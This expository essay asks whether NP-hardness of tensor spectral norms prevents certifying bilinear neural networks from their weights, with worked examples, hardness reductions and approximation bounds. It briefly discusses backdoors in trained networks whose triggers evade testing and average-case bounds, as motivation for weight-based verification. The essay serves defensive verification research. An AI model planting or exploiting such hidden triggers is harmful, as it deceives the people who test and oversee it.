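# Does worst-case NP-hardness limit what can be read from a trained network's weights?

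## What would it mean to certify a network from its weights, and why might NP-hardness prevent it?

A trained neural network is a fixed function. Training sets its weights, a long list of numbers, and anyone who has them can compute the network's output on any input. Most knowledge about particular networks comes from doing this many times and looking at the results, but such tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input carries a certain trigger. Tests on ordinary inputs can miss it, however many are run. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for comparing networks by their weights instead of by samples of their behaviour in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*

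Certifying a network from its weights means proving a statement about its output on every input in some region by computing on the weights, without running the network on data. For example, one could prove that no input of length 1 produces an output longer than 4. For one class of networks, the best such bound is a norm of a tensor, and computing that norm is NP-hard. NP-hardness may therefore rule out weight-only certification in general, but it is much less clear whether it does so for networks that people actually train.

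### Layers that are explicit polynomials

An ordinary layer applies a nonlinear function (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) to each entry of an intermediate vector, which makes it hard to trace how weights and inputs combine. A bilinear layer instead applies two linear maps, W and V, to the input x, multiplies the results entry by entry, and mixes the products with a third matrix P. Each entry of Wx and Vx is a weighted sum of the input coordinates, so each output is a quadratic form, meaning a sum of terms like x₁x₂ or x₁², each with its own coefficient.

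Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the coefficients for one output into an interaction matrix Q, so that the output for input x equals xᵀQx. Because x₁x₂ = x₂x₁, only the symmetric part of Q affects the output, so Q can be taken to be symmetric. The interaction matrix for a weighted combination of outputs (an output direction) is the same weighted combination of their matrices. Stacking the matrices for all the outputs gives the layer's weight tensor, which has one index for the output and two for the input. A tensor is an array with some number of indices, called its order, so a matrix has order two and the weight tensor has order three.

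A stack of bilinear layers still computes a polynomial, but one of higher degree, with a higher-order weight tensor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extend this approach to attention and treat a whole transformer as one tensor. They never write that tensor out, since they can work with its layer-by-layer factors. The approach requires a change of architecture. Many competitive language models use SwiGLU, a close relative of the bilinear layer that keeps a nonlinear function on one of the two maps. Pearce and colleagues describe bilinear layers as performing only slightly worse than SwiGLU.

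### A layer small enough to certify by hand

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = 3x₁² + x₂²
y₂ = 4x₁x₂

The interaction matrix of y₁ is diagonal, with entries 3 and 1. The matrix of y₂ has zeros on the diagonal and 2s off it, because the coefficient 4 splits evenly between x₁x₂ and x₂x₁. The eight entries of these two matrices make up the weight tensor.

For either output alone, finding the largest value on inputs of length 1 is an eigenvalue problem, which computers solve routinely for matrices with thousands of rows. The largest value of y₁ is 3, at the input (1, 0). The largest value of y₂ is 2, at the input with both coordinates equal to 1/√2.

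The longest output vector has length √(28/3), about 3.06. This is less than √(3² + 2²), about 3.61, because the two outputs peak at different inputs. If the input is (cos θ, sin θ) and c = cos 2θ, then y₁ = 2 + c and y₂ = 2 sin 2θ, so the squared length of the output is 8 + 4c − 3c². This is greatest at c = 2/3, where it equals 28/3.

That number is the spectral norm of the weight tensor. Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, define the spectral norm of an order-three tensor as the largest absolute value it takes when a unit vector is fed into each of its three indices. Here one vector is an output direction and the other two are inputs. The definition allows the two inputs to differ, whereas the layer uses the same input twice, but this doesn't change the maximum when the interaction matrices are symmetric. The best output direction points along the output vector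 and gives that vector's length. The spectral norm is therefore exactly the worst-case output length over unit inputs.

The Frobenius norm is much easier to compute. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 1 + 4 + 4) = √18, or about 4.24. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, so 4.24 is a correct bound on the output's length, though 39% too high. The Frobenius norm is closer to an average. If the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the mean squared length of the output is twice the squared Frobenius norm plus a correction from the diagonals of the interaction matrices, which here gives 36 + 16 = 52. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute such Gaussian averages exactly, from the weights alone, for deep polynomial networks. Around the unit circle, the root-mean-square output length of the little layer is about 2.55.

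A third number comes from an unfolding, which is the tensor rearranged as a matrix. With a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, the rows are (3, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 2, 0). The largest singular value of this matrix is √10, about 3.16. This number too can be too high but never too low, because the matrix calculation allows any unit vector of four numbers, while the layer produces only those whose entries are products of input coordinates. The unfolding is very accurate for this layer but can be much less accurate for large tensors.

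What would convince a sceptic that the true answer is no more than √(28/3)? The following identity would:

(28/3)(x₁² + x₂²)² − (y₁² + y₂²) = (1/3)(x₁² − 5x₂²)²

The right-hand side is a square, so it is never negative. The squared length of the output therefore never exceeds 28/3 on unit inputs. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out, without knowing how it was found. A certificate is a quickly checkable proof that a quantity does not exceed a stated bound, and a sum-of-squares certificate proves the bound by exhibiting squares. Lower bounds are simpler to prove because one example is enough. The input (1, 0) shows that an output can be at least 3 units long.

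### Worst cases and typical cases

With two outputs, finding the worst case meant searching over one angle. With a thousand outputs, the possible output directions form a sphere in a thousand dimensions. Each direction still gives an easy eigenvalue problem, but there are far too many directions to search. This difficulty doesn't arise for one fixed output of one bilinear layer. *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm* (2022) describes the general pattern in its introduction as a "drastic phase transition" between tensors of order two and order three, where computing the rank, singular values and spectral norm goes from easy to NP-hard.

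NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates efficiently into it. A polynomial-time algorithm that solved every instance of an NP-hard problem would therefore solve everything in NP, making NP equal to P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but nearly everyone in the field expects that they do. Similarly, if every true upper bound on a spectral norm had a short certificate, then every "no" answer to a problem in NP would also have a short proof, which most complexity theorists doubt as well.

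NP-hardness is worst-case hardness, which means any efficient algorithm must fail on some instances, though these may be rare or unusual. Average-case hardness concerns typical instances from a stated distribution, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easier on average. *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) is about certifying that a matrix roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector. Computing a quantity that would settle this is NP-hard, but the paper identifies a regime in which the decision problem is much more tractable on average than the worst-case result suggests.

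*Average-Case Integrality Gap for Non-Negative Principal Component Analysis* (2020) gives a standard definition of a certification algorithm, which must return a valid upper bound on every instance but a good one only on typical instances. *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Maxima of Random Tensors on the Sphere* (2016) applies the same standard to tensors with random entries. Such an algorithm can be useful without solving an NP-hard problem, since it may return a poor bound on hard instances. Neither worst-case nor average-case theory fits trained weights neatly, because no adversary picks the weights to defeat an algorithm and they are not independent random numbers.

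### From a hard norm to an unreadable network

The argument against weight-only certification is an inference from the theorems, and it runs as follows.

1. For a bilinear layer, the tightest bound on the length of the output over all unit inputs is the spectral norm of the weight tensor.
2. Computing the spectral norm of an order-three tensor is NP-hard.
3. So, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds the tightest bound for every such network.
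4. So reading the weights alone fails for the networks that people train.

Step 1 is algebra, as the small layer above illustrates. If the layer has constant terms, the usual approach is to append a 1 to the input, but the norm can then be too large because it lets that entry vary along with the rest. Step 2 is a theorem of Hillar and Lim. Step 3 follows because the tensors in their proof have symmetric slices, so each is the weight tensor of some bilinear layer. Returning to ordinary architectures would not help either, since *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that a basic verification problem for feedforward networks is NP-complete (in NP and NP-hard) even at low numerical precision.

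Step 4 is the disputed step. It does not follow from step 3, and each main objection is to a different phrase in step 4.

The structure reply to "every such network" is that training produces special weights, which may not include the hard instances. The weights might have low multilinear rank, meaning that for each index of the tensor, a small subspace contains everything the tensor acts on. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) defines this rank formally in terms of ordinary matrix ranks, which makes it easy to compute. The weights might also be sparse, or nearly decomposable, meaning equal to a sum of parts that one can analyse separately plus a small remainder.

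There is some reason to expect training to avoid worst cases. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that deep networks can express functions that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot learn in polynomial time. Networks still learn practical tasks well, so these tasks presumably have some structure that the worst cases lack. But this argument is about how hard functions are to learn, and a function that is easy to learn could still produce weights that are hard to certify.

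The structure reply also needs a proof. Pearce and colleagues find that they can discard most of the eigenvectors of an image classifier's interaction matrices and lose almost no accuracy. This is good evidence of low-rank structure, but accuracy is measured on test images, and the discarded part of the weights could still matter on an input unlike any of them. A proof would also have to bound the effect of the discarded part on every input. If that part is an unstructured tensor, computing its spectral norm is the original problem again, though a crude bound will do if the discarded part is small enough.

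According to the approximation reply, nobody needs "the tightest bound", which here is the exact spectral norm. If any output shorter than 5 is safe, the Frobenius bound of 4.24 is enough to certify the layer above. What matters is an algorithm's approximation factor and how fast it grows with the size of the network. This factor is the largest ratio between the computed bound and the true value that the algorithm allows on any instance.

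The distribution reply replaces the worst-case bound over all unit inputs with a bound on an average or a probability over a stated distribution of inputs. Some of these averages can be computed directly from the weights, as the Gaussian calculation showed. But such a bound can miss a backdoor, because a trigger that almost never occurs under the chosen distribution hardly changes the average.

### Certifying a network and describing it

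Step 4 relies on the vagueness of the phrase "reading the weights." The theorems concern upper bounds, while much of the work on weights aims to describe how a network works.

The small layer shows that a description of a mechanism can be very different from a proof of a bound. The layer's first output is a weighted sum of squares, and its second is proportional to the product of the coordinates. That description of the mechanism is complete, but it does not include the number 3.06. The sum-of-squares identity gives very little information about the mechanism, although it proves the bound.

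Mechanistic interpretability mostly aims to describe the internal workings of trained networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, forming hypotheses about what the components do, and testing those hypotheses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of the field, so an explanation must be something that evidence could overturn. A proof about every input is a different kind of claim. The two are not entirely separate, though, because Sharkey and colleagues count successful prediction, even on arbitrary inputs, as one mark of understanding a network. Someone who wanted a guarantee of successful prediction on all inputs would be asking for something close to a certificate.

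Describing a layer's weights can be as hard as certifying the layer. The simplest kind of pattern in a weight tensor pairs one output direction with one input direction, and the best-fitting such pattern is the tensor's best rank-one approximation. *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm* explains that finding this approximation is equivalent to computing the spectral norm. In the small layer, the best pattern accounts for 28/3 of the 18 units of squared weight, or about 52%. If the search falls short and finds a pattern that captures 50%, that pattern is still a true partial description, whereas finding an input that produces an output of length 3 gives no upper bound on output length.

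For a hardness theorem to apply to describing a network as well, the problem would have to be defined precisely, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Individual tasks can still be defined formally. In the closest published work to the four-step argument, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) formalise the search for a circuit, the smallest part of a ReLU network that reproduces the network's output, either on one given input or on every input. They prove that both versions are NP-hard, show that finding approximate answers is also intractable, and infer that reverse-engineering trained networks is much less feasible than many cognitive scientists hope.

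The inference from Adolfi and colleagues' theorems to trained networks has the same weak point as the inference from results about tensor norms. In one proof, they start from a graph and set the weights of a four-layer network by hand, so that a small enough circuit exists exactly when the graph contains a large enough group of vertices that are all joined to one another. An efficient circuit finder that worked on every network would therefore solve the clique problem, which is NP-complete. Nobody trained these networks, and the proof does not show whether training ever produces anything like them.

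## What has been proved hard, and which questions about a network inherit the hardness?

The second step of the argument against weight-only certification was that computing the spectral norm of an order-three tensor is NP-hard. That phrase covers several theorems, and they exclude less than one might think. For tensors with rational entries, which include any weights that a computer can store, Hillar and Lim prove the following:

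- For any nonzero rational number σ, deciding whether a tensor's spectral norm equals σ is NP-hard.
- Approximating the spectral norm is NP-hard if the relative error may be at most 1 − (1 + 1/(N(N − 1)))^(−1/2), which is about 1/(2N(N − 1)). Here N is the input size, the number of bits it takes to write the tensor down.
- Unless P = NP, the spectral norm has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. Such a scheme would accept any target error ε and run in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε.

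The second result is about lower bounds. The algorithm must return a number that never exceeds the spectral norm and falls short of it by no more than the allowed error. The result also applies to the upper bounds that certification needs, because dividing an upper bound by the largest factor by which it can exceed the norm gives an equally good lower bound.

### A graph problem inside one bilinear layer

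The proof starts from the clique problem, which Adolfi and colleagues also used for their result about circuits. Here the task is to find ω, the size of the largest clique in a graph. Hillar and Lim build a tensor from the graph so that ω can be computed from the tensor's spectral norm. The tensor can be read as a network with a single bilinear layer.

Motzkin and Straus published a theorem in 1965 that links cliques to quadratic forms. Each vertex of a graph gets a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to 1. The quadratic form is the sum, over all edges, of the product of the shares at the two ends. Twice its largest possible value is exactly 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the number of vertices in a largest clique. (Dividing the shares evenly over a largest clique achieves this, because the clique has ω(ω − 1)/2 edges and each contributes 1/ω².) If the share of vertex i is uᵢ², the shares add up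 to 1 exactly when the vector u has length 1, so u can serve as the input to a layer.

For a graph with v vertices and a whole number l, the layer has v inputs and two groups of outputs. The first group consists of l outputs, each equal to (u₁² + … + uᵥ²)/l. The second group has two outputs for every edge, both equal to uᵢuⱼ, where i and j are the ends of the edge. On inputs of length 1, the first group adds l × 1/l² = 1/l to the squared length of the output vector. The second group adds twice the sum of uᵢ²uⱼ² over the edges, which is at most 1 − 1/ω. The largest squared output length is therefore

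1 + 1/l − 1/ω.

(The outputs come in identical copies only to keep square roots such as √2 out of the weights, which have to be rational.)

This equals 1 exactly when l = ω. So a fast test for whether a spectral norm equals 1 would solve the clique problem, because we could build the layer for each l from 1 to v and find the one that passes.

For a triangle, ω = 3. With l = 3, the layer has three inputs and nine outputs, and its spectral norm is 1, which it reaches when all three inputs equal 1/√3. Deleting one edge reduces the largest clique to two vertices and removes two of the layer's outputs. The squared norm drops to 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 5/6, so the norm is about 0.913.

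Those two cases are 9% apart, but the gap shrinks quickly as cliques grow. If the question is whether a graph's largest clique has 511 or 512 vertices, then l = 511, and the spectral norm is 1 in the first case and about 1.0000019 in the second. The second theorem rules out this accuracy, about two parts in a million for N = 512. Strictly, N counts bits, and a graph with 512 vertices takes far more than 512 bits to write down, but the proof works just as well if N is the number of vertices, which is also the number of inputs to the layer. Rounding a weight to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for network weights, can change it by up to 0.4%.

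An algorithm that always came within 1% of the spectral norm would contradict none of the three theorems. (Whether coarser approximation is possible is a separate question.)

Hillar and Lim also show that computing the spectral norm remains NP-hard for symmetric tensors. A tensor is symmetric if swapping any two of its indices leaves it unchanged, and a symmetric order-three tensor amounts to a single cubic polynomial. This time the proof uses stable sets, which are sets of vertices in a graph with no edges between them. It turns a graph into a cubic polynomial with one variable xᵢ for each vertex and one variable yᵢⱼ for each pair of vertices, by adding up xᵢxⱼyᵢⱼ over all pairs without an edge. By a formula of Nesterov's, the largest value of this polynomial on the unit sphere is √(2/27) × √(1 − 1/α), where α is the size of the largest stable set. It again follows that there is no fully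 polynomial-time approximation scheme for the spectral norm unless P = NP.

The symmetric case matters for networks because it involves only one output. The maximum of a quadratic output over the unit sphere is an eigenvalue, but the maximum of a cubic output over the sphere is NP-hard to compute.

### Systems of equations inside two layers

A second bilinear layer can square the first layer's outputs and add up the squares, which gives the squared length of the first layer's output vector. Bounding one output of a two-layer network is therefore at least as hard as bounding the length of one layer's output vector.

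Deciding whether a network's output can ever be negative is NP-hard even for some simple two-layer networks. Suppose the first layer squares each input and the second applies a single quadratic form yᵀAy to the vector y of squares. The output is never negative exactly when yᵀAy ≥ 0 for every vector y without negative entries. A matrix A with this property is called copositive, and testing for copositivity is NP-hard. Hillar and Lim use this to show that deciding whether a quartic form (a polynomial whose terms all have degree four) is ever negative is also NP-hard.

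A more recent result concerns the existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ, a complexity class that contains NP. It consists of the problems that translate efficiently into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. A problem is ∃ℝ-hard if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it. *Tensor Spectral Threshold is ∃ℝ-Hard* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that it is ∃ℝ-hard to decide whether the spectral norm of an order-four tensor is at least a given rational number.

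The core of the proof is short. Take quadratic forms q₁, …, qᵣ in the variables z = (z₁, …, zₘ), and ask whether some nonzero z makes all of them zero. Scaling z doesn't affect the answer, so z may as well have length 1. Write |z| for the length of z, let Qᵢ be the symmetric matrix of qᵢ, let B be 1 plus the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of these matrices, and define

p(z) = B|z|⁴ − q₁(z)² − … − qᵣ(z)².

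On the unit sphere, the first term is B, and each later term subtracts a square. So p(z) never exceeds B, and equals B exactly when every qᵢ(z) is zero. The maximum of p is therefore B if the system has a solution and less than B otherwise.

This maximum equals the spectral norm of p's tensor. The spectral norm uses absolute values, so the two could differ if p took a large negative value. The choice of B rules this out, because qᵢ(z)² is at most the squared Frobenius norm of Qᵢ on the unit sphere, which keeps p(z) at least 1 there. The spectral norm also allows a different unit vector in each of the tensor's four indices, but Banach proved in 1938 that for symmetric tensors, using the same vector in every index gives the same maximum. The system therefore has a nonzero solution exactly when the spectral norm of p's tensor is at least B.

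This quartic is a two-layer bilinear network. The first layer computes r + 1 quadratic forms in the input, y₀ = |z|² and yᵢ = qᵢ(z) for i = 1, …, r. The second layer has one output, the quadratic form By₀² − y₁² − … − yᵣ², whose interaction matrix is diagonal with entries B, −1, …, −1. The network is small because each quadratic form needs at most m products in the hidden part of the layer.

For example, with two inputs, let q₁ = z₁² − z₂² and q₂ = z₁z₂. For both to be zero, z₁ and z₂ must have equal squares and one of them must be zero, so the only solution is z = 0. The squared Frobenius norms are 2 and 1/2, which gives B = 3.5. On the unit circle, with z = (cos θ, sin θ), the forms are q₁ = cos 2θ and q₂ = ½ sin 2θ. The sum of their squares is smallest when cos 2θ = 0, where it equals 1/4. The maximum of p is therefore B − 1/4 = 3.25.

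Without q₂, the system is solvable. B is 3, and the input with both coordinates equal to 1/√2 makes q₁ zero, so the maximum of p is exactly B. In the unsolvable system, which includes both q₁ and q₂, the maximum of p falls short of that system's B by a quarter.

### What the proof assumes, and one step that needs repair

Majumdar starts from polynomials of degree at most four rather than from quadratic forms. The problem is to decide whether such a polynomial has a zero in the box where every variable lies between −1 and 1. Majumdar assumes that this problem is ∃ℝ-hard and names the assumption as the paper's only outside input.

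The assumption is safe, because *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a compendium of results about the class, lists solving a system of quadratic equations inside such a box as ∃ℝ-complete. Squaring the equations and adding them gives a single polynomial of degree four whose zeros are the system's solutions.

Majumdar gets from the quartic polynomial to quadratic forms in three steps:

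1. An extra variable x₀ brings every term up to degree four, so that the polynomial becomes homogeneous. The original variables are now the ratios zᵢ/x₀.
2. For each i, another variable sᵢ and the equation zᵢ² + sᵢ² = x₀² keep the ratio zᵢ/x₀ between −1 and 1.
3. New variables stand for products of pairs of the old ones, which turns a quartic in the old variables into a quadratic in the new ones.

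The third step contains a mistake. Majumdar introduces a new variable u for the product of two old variables a and b, adds the equation u − ab = 0, and treats it as a quadratic form. But u has degree one and ab has degree two, so the equation isn't homogeneous and the construction of p doesn't apply to it.

A simple repair is to replace the equation with x₀u − ab = 0 and add a variable t for each product, with u² + t² = x₀². The second equation ensures that if x₀ is zero then everything else is zero too, which rules out spurious solutions. The proof can also skip the three steps and start from the question of whether a system of quadratic forms has a nonzero common zero. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* lists this question as ∃ℝ-complete and credits a 2013 paper by Schaefer. The proof then needs only the construction of p.

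According to the same compendium entry, Hillar and Lim's paper contains a flawed sketch of a hardness proof for this problem. Their theorems about the spectral norm don't depend on that sketch, because the proofs use cliques and stable sets instead.

Majumdar proves hardness but does not claim completeness. But for a tensor given by its entries, membership in ∃ℝ seems immediate, because "some unit vector z has |p(z)| ≥ B" is a statement that real numbers satisfying polynomial conditions exist.

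### What ∃ℝ-hardness adds to NP-hardness

Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ, and every problem in ∃ℝ can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time. Nobody has proved that ∃ℝ is larger than NP. If it is larger, the question "is the spectral norm at least B?" is not in NP, and some correct "yes" answers have no short proof.

An input that reaches the bound may not be usable as a proof, because its coordinates may be irrational or take exponentially many digits to write exactly. Hillar and Lim run into the same difficulty with tensor eigenvalues. An eigenvector is the natural proof that a number is an eigenvalue, but they know of no useful limit on how many digits an eigenvector needs, and they leave open whether the eigenvalue problem is in NP.

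When a lower bound has some slack, one can round the input and still have a proof, so the difficulty arises only when the true value sits on the threshold or extremely close to it. How close can it come without touching? Consider these eleven equations in eleven unknowns:

x₀² = 2x₀x₁, x₁² = x₀x₂, x₂² = x₀x₃, …, x₉² = x₀x₁₀, x₁₀² = 0.

If x₀ is zero, the equations force every other unknown to be zero. Otherwise we can set x₀ = 1. The first equation then makes x₁ equal to 1/2, and each later unknown is the square of the one before, giving 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and eventually x₁₀ = 2^(−512). This is not zero, so the last equation fails and the system has no nonzero solution. But it fails by only 2^(−1024), and p subtracts the square of that, so the maximum of p is below B, which is 18.5 here, by less than 10^(−600).

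Majumdar says the reduction preserves a constant gap δ between solvable and unsolvable systems, and infers that the reduction is therefore numerically stable. Each unsolvable system does have a positive gap, but the example shows that no single δ works for all of them. The general lower bounds on such gaps in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* are also doubly exponentially small.

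For certification, ∃ℝ-hardness therefore adds little in practice. Someone bounding a network's output has no practical need to distinguish a maximum of 18.5 from one of 18.5 minus 10^(−600). NP-hardness already made it unlikely that every true upper bound has a short certificate. In the clique construction, this holds even with gaps of a few parts in a million, which double-precision arithmetic can at least represent.

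### Sorting the questions

Whether a question about a network is hard depends on the number of layers, which outputs matter and the shape of the input set. The table covers the main cases. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and the other entries describe the worst-case difficulty of finding an exact answer.

| Question | Inputs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How large can one chosen output of one bilinear layer be? | ball | easy |
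| How long can the whole output vector of one bilinear layer be? | ball | NP-hard |
| Can one bilinear layer map a nonzero input to zero? | all | ∃ℝ-complete |
| How large can one output of two bilinear layers be? | ball | ∃ℝ-hard |
| How large can one chosen output of one bilinear layer be? | box | NP-hard |
| Do two polynomial networks compute the same function? | all | easy, with random choices |
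| Can a ReLU network produce an output in a given region? | linear constraints | NP-complete |

In the first row, the chosen output can be any weighted combination of outputs, such as the difference between two class scores. When Pearce and colleagues analyse a network that answers "true" or "false", they take the interaction matrix of the "true" score minus the "false" score, since only that difference affects the answer. On inputs of length 1, the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix bounds how far the first class's score can exceed the second's, and the smallest eigenvalue bounds how far the second's can exceed the first's.

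A classifier with ten classes has 45 pairs of classes, so solving 45 eigenvalue problems bounds how far any class's score can exceed any other's. Certifying the label of one image takes only nine comparisons, one for each wrong class. The ball is then centred on the image instead of on zero, which adds linear terms to the score difference. Maximising a quadratic function over a ball, known as the trust-region subproblem, still takes polynomial time. A single bilinear layer that chose among 50,000 tokens would need 49,999 such comparisons to certify one choice, which is a lot of computation but still tractable.

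The second row is harder than the first because a classifier compares a fixed list of scores, whereas the length of the output vector depends on every output direction. Finding the largest absolute value of any single output would require solving only one eigenvalue problem per output. But length is the natural measure for a layer in the middle of a network, where the whole vector goes on to the next layer and checking a short list of directions is not enough.

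The third row is the quadratic-forms problem again. A bilinear layer maps a nonzero input to zero exactly when its outputs, which are quadratic forms, have a nonzero common zero. If the layer has as many outputs as inputs, this happens exactly when its tensor has eigenvalue 0, as *The Complexity of Tensor Rank* (2016) explains. So one bilinear layer is enough for ∃ℝ-hardness when the question is whether several outputs can take specified exact values simultaneously.

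All the hardness results in the table require the number of inputs to grow. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* states that, for any fixed number of variables, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution, however many equations there are. But the running time grows steeply with the number of variables, so such an algorithm is of no direct use for a network with hundreds of inputs.

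### Boxes instead of balls

Research on image classifiers usually allows each pixel to change by up to a small amount ε, so the set of allowed inputs is a box. Even one output of one bilinear layer is hard to bound over a box.

The reason is another graph problem, maximum cut. Suppose the layer has one input xᵢ for each vertex and outputs the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4 over all edges. This function is convex, so over the box where every input lies between −1 and 1, it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every input is 1 or −1. These values split the vertices into two groups, and an edge contributes 1 if it runs between the groups and 0 otherwise. The maximum output is therefore the largest number of edges that any split can cut, and finding this number is NP-hard.

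For a triangle the answer is 2, since separating one vertex from the other two cuts two edges and no split cuts all three. The smallest ball around the box has radius √3, and the maximum over that ball is 2.25, which is easy to compute from an eigenvalue. This is an upper bound for the box, though not the exact answer.

Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, tackle the box problem directly for networks whose degree rises by one with each layer. For each wrong class, they look for the correct class's smallest lead over it anywhere in the box. If all these leads are positive, no allowed change to the image can alter the label.

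Their method is branch and bound. It repeatedly halves the box along its widest side and computes an upper and a lower bound on the minimum lead in each piece. The upper bound is the lead at an input found by gradient descent. For the lower bound, the method adds to the lead a quadratic term that is zero at the corners of the piece and negative inside, and makes this term strong enough for the sum to be convex. Gradient descent can find the minimum of a convex function, and since the sum is never above the lead, its minimum is a lower bound on the lead. If the lower bound for a piece is positive, the method discards the piece. If gradient descent finds a negative lead, it has found an input that changes the label.

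The two numbers get closer as the pieces get smaller, so the method converges to the exact answer. This is consistent with NP-hardness because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Equality is easy, near-equality is not

Some statements about every input are easy to check, such as the statement that two polynomial networks compute the same function. For two bilinear layers, one can compare their symmetric interaction matrices entry by entry. With many layers, the full list of coefficients becomes too long to write out, but one can instead compare the networks' outputs at a random point. If each coordinate of the point is a whole number drawn from S equally likely values, two different polynomials of degree D agree there with probability at most D/S. A stack of ten bilinear layers has degree 1,024, so with a million possible values per coordinate, two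 different stacks agree with probability at most about one in a thousand. Repeating the test with new random points makes the chance of error as small as one likes.

The test runs both networks, but on random numbers instead of data, and its conclusion holds for all inputs. The Gaussian similarity measure of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues can also establish that two networks are equal from their weights alone, without running either one.

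Suppose someone has compressed a network and wants to know that the new version never differs from the old one by more than 1% on any input of length 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the difference between two weight tensors is itself a valid weight tensor. The largest disagreement between two bilinear layers is therefore the spectral norm of their difference. Checking whether that difference is exactly zero is easy, but computing its spectral norm is NP-hard in general.

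### ReLU networks are hard too

Hardness results extend beyond polynomials to ReLU networks. The standard verification problem for these networks, called reachability, is to decide whether any input that meets given linear constraints produces an output that meets given linear constraints. If the output constraints describe a failure, "no" means that the network is safe. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them, confirming that the problem is NP-complete.

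Proving that reachability is NP-complete requires showing that it is in NP, so that every "yes" has a short proof. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the proof, without showing that its coordinates need only polynomially many digits. The same difficulty arose for tensor eigenvalues, but Sälzer and Lange avoid it for ReLU networks by using a list of which ReLU units are active, meaning that they receive a positive number. The list determines whether each unit passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. The problem then becomes a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities, which can be solved in polynomial time. Reachability can therefore also be decided in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU units, by trying every possible list.

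The other half of the proof shows that the problem is NP-hard by building a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses is the problem 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. Small groups of ReLU units compute "not" and "or", and the output counts the satisfied clauses. The construction needs inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts every number in between.

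Katz and colleagues added a component to each input that was meant to exclude the values in between. Sälzer and Lange show that it excluded nothing, because every input from 0 to 1 passed the test. Their replacement computes

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring this output to be zero restores the proof.

Sälzer and Lange also show that reachability stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and under tight restrictions on the weights. They remark that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness. But like Adolfi and colleagues, they set the weights of their hard instances by hand.

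Exact questions about ReLU networks are easier in one respect than exact questions about polynomial networks. If a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output, the list of active units always serves as a short proof. For a two-layer bilinear network and an exact threshold, there may be no short proof unless NP = ∃ℝ.

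## Are approximate bounds easier to compute, and are they tight enough to use?

A quantity can be NP-hard to compute exactly and still be easy to approximate. Ghosh (2025), in *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies*, contrasts 3-SAT with finding the largest stable set in a graph. For 3-SAT, a fast algorithm can find an assignment that satisfies about 7/8 as many clauses as the best one, and doing better is NP-hard. For stable sets, it is NP-hard to come within a factor of v^0.99 on graphs with v vertices.

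The largest clique is as hard to approximate as the largest stable set, since a clique in a graph is a stable set in the graph that joins exactly the pairs of vertices the original leaves unjoined. But Hillar and Lim's proof leaves open whether rough bounds on the spectral norm are easy to compute, because large differences in clique size can change the norm very little. The squared norm of their layer is 1 + 1/l − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. With l = 10, increasing ω from 10 to 1,000 raises the norm only from 1 to about 1.05.

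### How far off the unfolding can be

For a layer with n inputs, the unfolding bound is at most √n times the tensor's spectral norm. Each unit output direction has its own interaction matrix. The largest singular value of the unfolding is the largest Frobenius norm of these matrices, and the tensor's spectral norm is their largest absolute eigenvalue. The Frobenius norm of a symmetric n-by-n matrix is at most √n times its largest absolute eigenvalue.

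In the two-output example of the first section, the unfolding gave 3.16 against a true value of 3.06. A different layer with two inputs shows the worst case:

y₁ = x₁² − x₂²
y₂ = 2x₁x₂

Here y₁² + y₂² = (x₁² + x₂²)², so every unit input produces an output of length 1. The rows of the unfolding are (1, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and its largest singular value is √2, which exceeds the true maximum by the full factor of √n for n = 2. For 4,096 inputs the factor could be as large as 64, and tensors with random entries come within a constant factor of this.

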